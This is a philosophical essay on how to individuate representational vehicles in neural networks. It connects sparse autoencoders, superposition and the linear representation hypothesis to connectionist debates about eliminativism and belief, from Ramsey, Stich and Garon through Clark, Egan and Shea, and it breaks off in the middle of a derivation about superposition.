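# Superposition and the individuation of representational vehicles in neural networks

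## Activation vectors, features and what a representational vehicle is

A representational vehicle is a physical or computational state that carries a content. A blue line on a map is a vehicle, and its content is that a river runs there. Contents can be objects, properties or whole propositions, and very different vehicles can carry the same content. A sentence, for example, could also say that a river runs there. Individuating vehicles means saying where one ends and the next begins, and when the same vehicle occurs twice. This is easy enough for maps and sentences but hard for artificial neural networks, because their internal states are long lists of numbers in which many contents seem to share the same numbers, and researchers who try to separate the contents can get different results from the same list. The difficulty matters for questions about belief because, on one leading account,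 to believe something is to have an internal state with the right content.

A layer of a neural network produces an activation vector, which is a list of numbers, for each position in the input. To interpret a vector, researchers use a dictionary, a list of directions from which a few can be added to approximate the vector. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. When this network processes a picture of a blue square, a dictionary with six entries, one per colour and one per shape, breaks the resulting vector into blue plus square. A dictionary with nine entries, one per coloured shape, needs only its entry for blue square. Both reconstructions are correct, so we can't determine from them whether the network is in two states, one representing blue and one representing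 square, or in a single state representing blue square. Perhaps neither dictionary lists the states that the network is in.

### From text to a sum of directions

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input text into pieces, either words or parts of words, and assigns each piece a vector. (Engineers call the pieces tokens. Philosophers use the same word for a single occurrence of something repeatable, and only the philosophical sense matters for individuation.) Each layer then adds two things to the vector at each position: the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at that position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as follows, leaving out a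 normalisation step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. Since each module adds to what was already there, the vector after layer 8 is the starting vector plus sixteen contributions, two from each layer. This running total is called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, it has 768 numbers per position.

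It would be convenient if each number stood for one thing. In practice a single neuron often responds to several things that have nothing to do with one another. The residual stream presents a further obstacle: no operation there singles out the individual axes, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and keep the computation the same. Researchers therefore look for directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space. The projection $\phi^\top h$ then measures, roughly, how strongly the concept is present in $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should change the network's behaviour to match. In its strong version the hypothesis covers every concept, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

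$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

The weak version covers only some concepts. Barez and colleagues report considerable support for it. Simple linear classifiers can detect many properties from activations, and adding a single direction can steer a model's output. They also list counterexamples, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and so treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. One of their cautions bears directly on individuation. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but this does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

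In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not exactly perpendicular to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that anyone who asserts it needs a criterion for which features count as recoverable from the activation vector.

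### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the network under study. For an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $m$ entries, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$, it consists of two equations:

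$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\mathrm{enc}}x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\mathrm{dec}}f(x) + b^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It compares $x$ with $m$ learned patterns, and the function $\sigma$ turns negative results into zeros. After successful training what remains is a sparse code: $m$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder. The columns of $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and the decoder multiplies each column by its number in the code, adds up the results and adds a fixed offset. One dictionary entry together with its activation value is a latent. Training adjusts the weights so as to lower the loss:

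$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the values in the code, which penalizes using many latents at once; $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The penalty uses a sum because a direct count of active latents has no slope for the training procedure to follow. But as Barez and colleagues explain, an SAE could avoid this penalty without being any sparser, by shrinking every value in the code and lengthening the columns to compensate. Researchers therefore usually fix the columns at length one. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values.

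To calculate the penalty for the blue square, let blue and square be perpendicular directions $b$ and $s$, each of length one, and let $x = b + s$. With the six-entry dictionary, two latents have the value 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. The nine-entry dictionary has a column of length one that points along $b + s$. Since $b + s$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, the latent for that column has the value $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct $x$ exactly, so with room for nine entries, training favours the compound over its parts. It would do so even if later layers handled colour and shape separately, because the loss contains no term for what those layers do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) appropriately calls the columns "candidate feature directions".

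The same choice arises on a larger scale in real networks. Leask and colleagues worked with eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 entries. As the dictionaries grew, the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44, while the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. The largest SAE was the most accurate, but that is not enough reason to choose it, since accuracy could not have decided between separate entries for blue and square and a single entry for blue square.

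### Two senses of "feature"

Much of the literature would describe this as a question about which features the network has, but the word "feature" is ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that it sometimes refers to a component of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. The component is a vehicle and the property is a content. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds both uses within individual papers. A 2020 paper on circuits by Olah and colleagues describes weights as connecting features, which must then be inside the network, but also describes neurons as recognising dog-related features, which must then be in the picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* mostly treats features as properties of the input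 that directions represent, but occasionally describes the features themselves as directions.

Usage has not settled since. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature is a pattern in the input and a "feature vector" is the direction that encodes it. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature is a unit of the SAE. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions, dictionary elements and circuit components among the meanings of "feature", and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The most useful convention is that of Leask and colleagues, who use "latent" for what belongs to the SAE and "feature" for what belongs to the data.

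"The network represents blue" is a claim about content, and it can be true whether or not the network has a separate vehicle for blue. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warned against inferring the properties of vehicles from the properties of contents. The content *blue square* has two parts, but its vehicle need not. The same content can also have different vehicles. If someone reasons about a triangle with pen and paper and later repeats the reasoning in imagination, the content is the same but the vehicles may well differ.

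Hurley also ties vehicles to tokens. A type is something repeatable and a token is one occurrence of it, as the word "the" is one type with many tokens on a page. For Hurley, a vehicle explains a particular thought on a particular occasion, whereas upbringing or evolution explains why the thinker has thoughts of that type at all. In a network, the tokening of a vehicle is its occurrence in one run on one input, and training takes the place of upbringing. A rule of individuation therefore has to determine both how many vehicles the network tokens at one position and which tokenings on different inputs are of the same vehicle. The two dictionaries differ on both counts. If the network is shown a blue circle after the blue square, it tokens the vehicle for blue again according to the six-entry dictionary, but the two pictures have no vehicle in common according to the nine-entry dictionary.

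A dictionary entry may also not be a vehicle at all. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that theories of content now largely agree that a vehicle must carry information about what it represents and that the system must use that information. A good reconstruction is evidence only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the information about whether a subject is singular or plural and checking whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with the subject. Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one correct decomposition, since the most useful parts may depend on what a researcher is trying to explain.

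### What a belief would have to be

Even if someone found the vehicles, they would still need to establish whether any of them were beliefs. On the representationalist view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) presents it, a subject believes that *p* if and only if the subject has a representation of *p* that plays a belief-like role. So the system must token a state with the content *p*, and that state must be available as a premise where it is relevant and combine with desires to produce action. For example, someone who believes that the umbrella is in the hall and wants to stay dry goes to the hall.

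A list of active concepts does not specify which propositions a system represents or what attitude it takes to them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even when the proposition is known, the system might believe it, have it as a goal or suppose it for the sake of argument. If beliefs are attitudes to propositions, neither dictionary for the blue square lists a belief, since blue, square and blue square are not propositions.

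In other respects the requirement is quite weak. The representation need not resemble a sentence. Some philosophers think that beliefs are more like maps, and on a map one vehicle carries many contents. Moving a mountain north, for example, changes its distance from the coast and from every village. Nor must each belief be functionally discrete and cause behaviour individually, which is a stronger thesis called propositional modularity. But something in the system must have the content *p*, and anyone who asserts or denies that of a network needs some view about what the network's vehicles are.

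Rival accounts don't need such a view. For a dispositionalist, to believe that *p* is to have dispositions to act and reason as though *p* were the case. For an interpretationist, roughly, a system believes that *p* if ascribing the belief captures a pattern in its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines an alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan in the United States, and whose head might contain anything or nothing. If it seems obvious that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, internal structure seems secondary. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) makes a case of this kind for AI. It finds that highly capable language models behave coherently enough for ascriptions of belief to predict what they do, and it leaves open whether belief needs a particular kind of internal state. A dispositionalist could stop there, but a representationalist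 would take the coherence as evidence that something inside has the right content and role, and would still want to know what it is.

Where to look for a representational vehicle may depend on whether the attitude is occurrent or standing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath and has the thought in mind, and it is a standing belief for the rest of the day. Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in a network's activations and standing ones in its weights, which are set by training and then stay the same from one input to the next. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw a similar distinction using Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a latent in the model that became active for mentions of the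 Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they amplified the latent, the model turned every conversation to the bridge. The latent's activation changes with the input, but the model's disposition to produce that activation is in the weights and biases.

An SAE of the kind described above reads activations, so at best it finds occurrent states, but most beliefs are standing beliefs. If a language model still believes that Paris is the capital of France while it processes a report of a rugby match, it may have no activation with that content at the time. A representationalist could answer that the standing belief is just a readiness to token the right activation when the subject comes up. This answer is simple, but it comes close to accepting dispositionalism about most beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about a chess program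 that nearly always brings its queen out early, although nothing in it represents that policy. The worry is that representationalism may collapse into its rivals if the pattern alone is enough for belief. A representationalist could instead answer that the weights contain a vehicle for the belief about Paris, much as a computer's memory might contain a sentence. But a network does not have a separate set of weights for each fact, and the weights that help produce an activation about Paris also help produce activations about many other things.

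## The connectionist argument that distributed storage leaves no separate beliefs

Each weight in a neural network helps store many facts at once. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon 1990) presents a well-known argument from this fact, concluding that if certain networks are the right models of human memory, beliefs don't exist. Connectionism is the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by what they believe and want. An eliminativist about beliefs thinks that they, like phlogiston, don't exist.

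Ramsey and colleagues defended only the conditional claim that if the networks are good models of memory, then people don't have beliefs. They thought it was too early to say whether the networks were good models, and they pointed out that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the same argument to reject the networks. The conditional is what matters for the individuation of vehicles, because it depends on whether a network that stores all its facts in the same weights could contain anything that corresponds to a single belief.

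### Propositional modularity

According to Ramsey and colleagues, people ordinarily take beliefs to be functionally discrete, to have meaning, and to cause behaviour and further beliefs. Propositional modularity is the thesis that beliefs are like this. (It has nothing to do with the better-known thesis that the mind consists of specialised modules.)

Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose them one at a time. For example, it seems possible for Henry to hide his car keys in the refrigerator, take a nap, and wake up having forgotten only where the keys are. This doesn't imply that he could have had the belief in isolation, since he needed to know something about cars and refrigerators to acquire it. It also doesn't imply that the belief always affects what he does. He might believe for weeks that the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom.

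The requirement of meaning concerns generalisations. People who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby, and this generalisation groups people by the content of their beliefs. "Believes that there is a dog nearby" is a projectable predicate, which means that what holds of some of the people it describes is a guide to what holds of the others. "Is made of copper" is also projectable, unlike "belongs to someone called Henry".

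The example of Inspector Clouseau illustrates the causal requirement. A butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough for that conclusion, but people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one he used. If he used the belief about the train, then his belief about the hotel played no part in the inference, even though he held it. Ramsey and colleagues describe a parallel case with desires, in which Alice has two reasons to go to her office but only one of them causes her to go.

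Many older psychological models of memory have all these features. In a semantic network, for instance, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the others, and can check whether a given search through the network reached the node for "cats have paws".

### Networks A and B

The argument concerns networks that differ from this in two ways. They spread the information about any one proposition over many weights and biases (a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its input). Their hidden units, the ones between input and output, also don't individually stand for anything a person could easily name. The term for this second property is "subsymbolic". It comes from *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, in which Smolensky (1988) takes the numbers in such networks to correspond to features finer than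 the concepts people consciously use for the task.

Ramsey and colleagues limit their argument to networks offered as models of cognition itself, in competition with models such as semantic networks. If a network models only the machinery on which another cognitive system runs, that system could still have many separate beliefs. A language model is itself the candidate believer, so there is no need to ask whether it models one well. But it could still be the machinery for a system with discrete states at a higher level of description.

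Ramsey and colleagues' example is Network A, a small network they trained to judge whether sentences are true. It has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. "Dogs have fur" is encoded as 11000011 00001111, where the left half stands for dogs and the right half for fur. They trained the network on sixteen sentences, ten true and six false (such as "Fish have legs"), using backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error in the output. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

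The input codes show how much the sentences share. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 64 weights from input to hidden units, 4 from hidden units to output, and 5 biases, so all its information is stored in 73 numbers. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units and therefore uses 32 of the 64 input weights. "Dogs have paws" switches on six of the same eight units, so it uses 24 of those 32 weights. The other eight are also used for sentences about legs, fleas and fins. The output weights and biases are used for every sentence, so none of the 73 numbers is used only for "dogs have fur".

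Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no distinct part of Network A represents that dogs have fur, or any other proposition. They therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether the representation that dogs have fur played a role in a particular computation, although the question has a straightforward answer in a semantic network.

They then trained Network B in the same way with one more sentence, "Fish have eggs". The differences between A and B were many and widespread, and none corresponded to the added proposition, whereas in a semantic network the addition would be one more node. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would any network trained on a few more or fewer sentences. Ramsey and colleagues see nothing that all these networks have in common in connectionist terms, and they call the class "a chaotically disjunctive set". If people were like these networks,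 "believes that dogs have fur" would not be projectable.

The comparison with Network B adds less than it seems to. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, notes that networks of the same design usually end up with quite different weights even after training on the same examples, because their random starting weights and the order of the examples differ. Two networks trained on the original sixteen sentences could well have differed just as widely, so the differences between A and B don't measure how widely the seventeenth fact is spread. Training Network A further on "Fish have eggs" and checking which weights changed would have been more informative. The argument from shared weights within Network A doesn't depend on the comparison.

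Ramsey and colleagues need a further step to get from the failure of modularity to the non-existence of beliefs, because a theory can be wrong about things that do exist. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody infers that their planets didn't exist. Scientists did conclude that caloric, the fluid that was supposed to be heat, didn't exist once they discovered that heat is molecular motion. Ramsey and colleagues think that beliefs would turn out not to exist either, because nothing in a network like A resembles them closely enough. They admit that how close the resemblance must be is a judgement call.

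### Three attempts to find the separate beliefs

Some critics doubted that a network like Network A could store thousands of propositions, or learn a single new one as easily as Henry does when someone tells him where his keys are. This doubt does not refute Ramsey and colleagues' argument, which concerns only what would follow if such networks were accurate models of human memory. The worry about scale no longer holds, because large language models can store thousands of propositions. They can also take in a single new fact from their input text without retraining, though that fact is held only in the activations and the weights do not change.

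Other critics accepted networks of this kind but argued that the networks do contain separate beliefs. One suggestion was that the weights contain a discrete code that is hard to see. A computer running a word processor may scatter the parts of each sentence over distant memory addresses, so that someone looking through the memory can't locate any sentence. Yet each sentence is functionally discrete, because a person who understood the system could erase it and leave the rest. Ramsey and colleagues reply that this is a mere possibility and that the critic must give some reason to believe it. But they concede that they have no argument against it, and that if anyone found such a code their own argument "would be seriously undermined".

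This is a large concession, because the evidence against a hidden code is that none is apparent in the weights, and the computer example shows that this is weak evidence. In 1990 it was still reasonable to put the burden of proof on the critic, who had no method for finding a code. There are now several candidate methods, including SAEs.

Another suggestion was that beliefs are patterns of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values fix a point in a four-dimensional space, each sentence has its own point, and the belief might be the network's being at that point. Ramsey and colleagues object that beliefs last, whereas the pattern for a sentence exists only while the network is processing that sentence. Most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials have believed it for years and rarely think about it. They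 add that a person has many beliefs at once, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

The objection about duration seems right. The one about number is weaker because, if the linear representation hypothesis is correct, a single pattern can be a sum of several directions and so carry several contents. A further difficulty, which Ramsey and colleagues don't mention, is that "Fish have legs" also produces a pattern in the hidden units, though the network then rejects it. At best, then, the pattern is the vehicle of a proposition that the network is evaluating, and something else must determine whether the network accepts or rejects it.

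The last suggestion was that a standing belief is a disposition to produce the right pattern. Dispositions last even when nothing triggers them, as a sugar cube is soluble when there is no water near it. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions are not discrete, because the same weights underlie all of them. If Clouseau's brain were such a network, it would have one disposition to produce the pattern about the train and another to produce the pattern about the hotel. Ramsey and colleagues can make no sense of the idea that on Tuesday the disposition about the train contributed to his conclusion while the one about the hotel did not.

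But Network A is a poor test of this. It takes in one sentence and returns one verdict. It never uses one stored proposition as a premise for another, so Clouseau's situation can't arise in it. In a network that works through several steps, the disposition about the train might produce its pattern on the way to the conclusion, while the disposition about the hotel produced nothing. The two dispositions would then differ, even if they shared all their weights.

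### Clark's counterfactual test

The philosopher Andy Clark accepted that storage in these networks is superposed, meaning that many items share the same weights, but still thought that individual beliefs could be causes. Stich sets out and answers this proposal in *Do True Believers Exist?*. Clark first asks whether a system qualifies as a believer, which on his view takes a grasp of the relevant concepts and a conscious mental life. If it qualifies, he sees no need to find a separate state for each belief. He counts a belief as a cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without it. For example, when someone sees a car crash and dials 999, her belief that there has been a crash is a cause because she would not have dialled without it. Her belief that cats have fur is not a cause, since she would have dialled anyway.

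Stich replies that the test fails when another belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau infers the butler's guilt from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. If so, Clark's test wrongly implies that the belief about the train was not a cause, because Clouseau would have drawn the conclusion without it. Stich points out that such cases are common, since people often have several grounds for what they conclude.

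Reserve causes are a problem for any simple counterfactual account of causation. If two people throw stones at a window and one stone gets there first, the window would have broken even without it. But one can look to see which stone hit the glass. Someone who thinks that beliefs have separate vehicles could, in principle, similarly check which vehicle was active in Clouseau. Clark designed his test to work without separate vehicles, so he has nothing to check when the test gives the wrong answer.

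It is also unclear how to apply the test to a network. One has to know what the network would have been like without the belief, and in Network A many different changes to the 73 numbers would reverse the verdict on "dogs have fur", each with its own side effects on the other verdicts. To say which change removes just the one belief is already to say a good deal about how the network stores it. (Researchers now try to edit single facts in language models, so this is partly an empirical matter.)

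Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark later rejected the requirement the test was meant to satisfy, that folk psychology needs beliefs to be straightforward causes. Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, explains that people who ascribe a belief are commenting on a whole body of skills, and that the only vehicles of such contents may be "whole situated organisms". He doubts that a region in the activation space of any single network encodes a familiar belief. One reason is that brain damage tends to break up abilities such as recognising faces or everyday objects in ways that nobody would have predicted from the outside. This suggests that the inner networks specialise in fragments with no everyday names.

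The argument by Ramsey and colleagues does not undermine the view that the whole organism is the vehicle of each of its beliefs, but that view is of little use to a representationalist. It gives all the beliefs the same vehicle, so the question of how to individuate vehicles has a trivial answer.

### Whether common sense requires separate vehicles

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, grants that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity, though not to a strict version, because beliefs don't come and go entirely one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something. But she denies that a modular belief needs a discrete structure to realise it. Ramsey and colleagues infer from the lack of a discrete part for each proposition that the representation of a proposition plays no causal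 role in the network. This follows only if a representation must be a discrete part to be a cause, and Egan finds no argument for that. A state that extends over the whole network may have effects too.

Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics although, she supposes, the chemical structure that realises it has no distinct role in biochemistry. This is a poor example, because biochemists had already traced the disease to a change in a single base of a haemoglobin gene, which is a very local cause. A recording of a duet for violin and piano would be a better one. The two instruments share one groove on the record, and no stretch of it belongs to either, but the violin may still be the one that wakes a sleeping listener.

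The duet also shows what is missing from Egan's reply. We can blame the violin because the two sounds are different components of the groove, with different frequencies, and we could filter out either one. Ramsey and colleagues can accept that a distributed state may be a cause. Their complaint about dispositions was that one belief's causal contribution can't be separated from another's. If the belief about the train and the belief about the hotel were both just the state of the whole network, each would be involved whenever the other was, and nothing would make it true that Clouseau had used one and not the other. There must be some difference between the two cases, though it need not be local.

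Egan would still say that common sense includes no view about what the difference is. Children of six or seven ascribe beliefs and desires competently, and she knows of no evidence that they have opinions about how a mind realises them. Her account requires behaviour to have internal causes, so it is not a form of behaviourism. A robot that Martians moved by remote control would have no beliefs of its own, however human its behaviour, but almost any other internal organisation would be enough.

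Bogdan (2015), in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, turns a similar thought into a dilemma. On a weak reading, propositional modularity requires only that something in the head implement states that people describe as discrete. Common sense may well be committed to that, but no discovery about networks could refute it. On a strong reading, the implementing parts must themselves be discrete. A network could refute this version, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that common sense includes it. He remarks, for example, that if introspection counted as evidence about architecture, connectionism would win easily, because his own spontaneous thinking consists mostly of loose and unfocused associations.

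Bogdan also thinks that anyone who wants the strong version should want more than separate whole sentences in the head. A person can believe that Cicero was an orator without believing that Tully was, even though Tully is Cicero. The effects of a belief therefore depend on the parts of its content, and a theory of how beliefs cause things would have to find vehicles for those parts. Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, instead disputes the description of common sense. On his account, everyday beliefs are not basically discrete. Which belief someone has depends moderately on her other beliefs, which leaves room for some discreteness.

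It is hard to decide between these readings of common sense, and Stich came to think that philosophers had gone about it in the wrong way. In his 1994 review, he includes himself among those who had made claims from the armchair about what ordinary people think, when the question is empirical. Egan's evidence about children is a start, but it concerns what children can be shown to have opinions about. Ramsey and colleagues rely instead on the way people talk as if Clouseau must have used one belief, the other, or both. People who talk that way could be presupposing a great deal that they have no opinion about.

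By the time he answered Clark, Stich also doubted the final step of the argument. Even if common sense makes many false claims about beliefs, it takes a theory of reference to conclude that the word "belief" refers to nothing. A strict theory would imply that there were no planets if people had made a few mistakes about them, while a lenient one would imply that phlogiston exists and is what chemists now call oxygen. Stich had once expected the right theory to lie between these, but he came to think that there is no right theory for such cases, so eliminativism is probably neither true nor false. The question about vehicles is more definite, since a network either has separable states for separate propositions or it doesn't, whatever we call them.

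### Clusters of activation patterns

If the parts of a network are not its vehicles, we have to say what else could be. Shea thinks much of the difficulty in identifying them comes from a tacit assumption that each hidden unit represents some feature and that a pattern across the layer represents a combination of such features. On that assumption, the contents are long, unnatural disjunctions, because a typical unit responds to many unrelated things. They also change whenever someone adds or removes a unit, and they rarely match between networks.

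He therefore begins with what a good way of typing vehicles would have to do, before assigning any contents. It should satisfy four desiderata:

- It abstracts from particular patterns of activation and from the weights of the individual network.
- It captures some underlying property of the network that could be the mechanism by which the network performs its task.
- It generalises to other networks that have learned the same task.
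- It helps to explain how the network gives correct answers to new inputs that were not in its training set.

He proposes that the vehicles are clusters in activation space. For a layer of $n$ units, each pattern of activation is a point in an $n$-dimensional space. To find the clusters, one plots the hidden-layer point for each training example that the trained network classifies correctly. These points often form groups whose members are close together compared with the spread of all the points. Each group is a cluster, and two inputs token the same vehicle if their points fall into the same cluster.

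NETtalk, a network from 1987, learned to pronounce written English. Its output units stand for articulatory features, such as whether a sound is voiced, and a combination of features picks out a phoneme. When its designers grouped the patterns in the hidden layer by distance, they found that the network had separated vowels from consonants. According to Shea, a pattern in the vowel cluster represents that the current input is a vowel. If a new input that is a consonant produces a pattern in that cluster, the network misrepresents it. If new inputs mostly produce patterns in the correct cluster, that explains why the network can pronounce words it was not trained on. He describes these contents as very simple. The network only classifies its current input, and the content has no separate vehicles for subject and predicate.

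Shea's reason for choosing closeness over some other relation is that points close together have similar effects on the next layer. If $W$ is the matrix of weights leading out of the layer, then for two patterns $h_1$ and $h_2$

$$\lVert Wh_1 - Wh_2 \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert$$

so a small difference between the patterns makes at most a small difference to what the next layer receives, provided that the weights are not too large. Shea goes further and claims that closeness is the only thing that ensures similar treatment. It is the only thing that does so for any moderate set of weights, but a trained network has one particular set. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ only along a direction that $W$ multiplies by zero, they have exactly the same effect on the next layer, however far apart they are. Clusters are therefore one natural way to group patterns by their effects,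 and directions are another.

Shea's proposal suggests an answer to the complaint that networks which store the same information have nothing in common. Networks A and B have different weights, and presumably different exact points for "dogs have fur", but they might group their inputs in the same way. If networks with the same training regularly did so, they would share a property that could be described in connectionist terms and used in generalisations. The earlier proposal, which identified each belief with a single point, could not answer this complaint.

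Clusters may not restore separate beliefs, however. Shea argues against eliminativism that hidden layers turn out to represent familiar properties, such as being a vowel, so nobody is forced to ascribe bizarre contents. This addresses a worry about strange contents, but Ramsey and colleagues were worried about separateness. In Network A, whose only task is to tell true sentences from false ones, a cluster would probably contain the points for several sentences and represent something they share, perhaps that they are true, so it would not be a vehicle for "dogs have fur".

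Clusters also don't fully settle how to individuate vehicles. Shea allows that their boundaries may be vague and that there are various methods for counting them. In NETtalk, the vowel and consonant clusters divide further into types of sound, so the number of clusters depends on where one stops dividing. His proposal also has two versions. In the radical version, all patterns in a cluster count as the same vehicle, as a computer engineer counts every voltage between 0 and 1.4 volts as a 0. If differences within a cluster matter to later processing, Shea adds a lower level of description to capture them. In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the vectors at the centres of the clusters, and any other pattern is a combination of these. The two versions can differ on the blue square from the previous section. If blue squares form their own cluster, the layer contains one vehicle under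 the radical version, whereas under the modest version one pattern can combine several, much as with a dictionary.

In a later paper, *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) again asks philosophers to be explicit about which entities are supposed to bear content, and again uses his answer to defend representation in connectionist systems. Ramsey and colleagues were fairly explicit that they were looking for the vehicles of standing beliefs among the weights and biases. Shea looks among the activations, so both sides can be right about the networks they discuss.

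### Weights or activations

The two examples that introduced propositional modularity also differ on this point. Henry loses a belief that he was not thinking about, so if he were a network, the loss would have to be a change in his weights or biases. Clouseau's weights can be the same whether he thinks of the train or the hotel, so the difference between the two inferences has to be in his activations. Clark's test involves both weights and activations, since he imagines removing a standing belief to find out what happened in one episode.

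Egan suggests that a network's learning history and connection strengths may explain its standing beliefs, and that the current pattern of activation in its hidden units may explain its occurrent ones. Ramsey and colleagues seem to demand a single account of both, but Egan replies that symbolic theories can't give one either. A person has far more standing beliefs than any plausible store of symbols could hold, so defenders of these theories posit explicit symbols only for the beliefs that figure in episodes of thinking and treat the rest as dispositions. If dispositions in a network don't count as beliefs, then most of the beliefs in a mind that runs on symbols don't count either.

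SAEs usually decompose activations, so their results bear more directly on Clouseau than on Henry. If an SAE had one latent for the hotel's closure and another for the cancelled train, only the train latent was active while the network drew its conclusion, and removing that latent changed what the network did next, this would be good evidence that the network had used one premise and not the other. Ramsey and colleagues said nobody could make sense of that distinction in a distributed system. The evidence would not show that the network stores the two facts separately. For example, a network that sorts pictures of animals may have a separate output unit for each species, while the weights between its input and hidden layers serve many species.

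Ramsey and colleagues admitted that their argument would be seriously undermined if networks contained a hidden code for stored propositions, like the sentences scattered through a computer's memory, any one of which a knowledgeable person could erase. The equivalent in a network would be a way to change the weights so that one fact disappeared and the others stayed. Egan cites a very simple network by Forster and Saidel in which a single representation can be added or deleted in this way, even though it is distributed over the network. So shared weights do not by themselves prevent a network from losing one fact at a time, and Ramsey and colleagues would need a further reason to think that larger networks can't lose facts individually.

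## How a network packs more features than it has dimensions

Features that share an activation vector may still be separable, as may facts that share weights. Separation is easy if the features have perpendicular directions, because then no feature affects the projection onto another feature's direction. But a space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a layer with 4,096 numbers probably has to represent more than 4,096 features of text. Superposition fits in more features by using directions that aren't all perpendicular. This causes interference, which is the error that other active features introduce when one feature is read.

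A neuron can respond to several unrelated features without superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, though, and reversing the rotation loses no information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore defines superposition by the features' directions. Each direction must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover all the features to within a stated error.

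### How many directions fit

The overlap of two unit vectors $u$ and $v$ is their inner product $u \cdot v$. It is 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with many dimensions, two unit vectors chosen at random are almost always close to perpendicular. A standard tail bound gives

$$P(|u \cdot v| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

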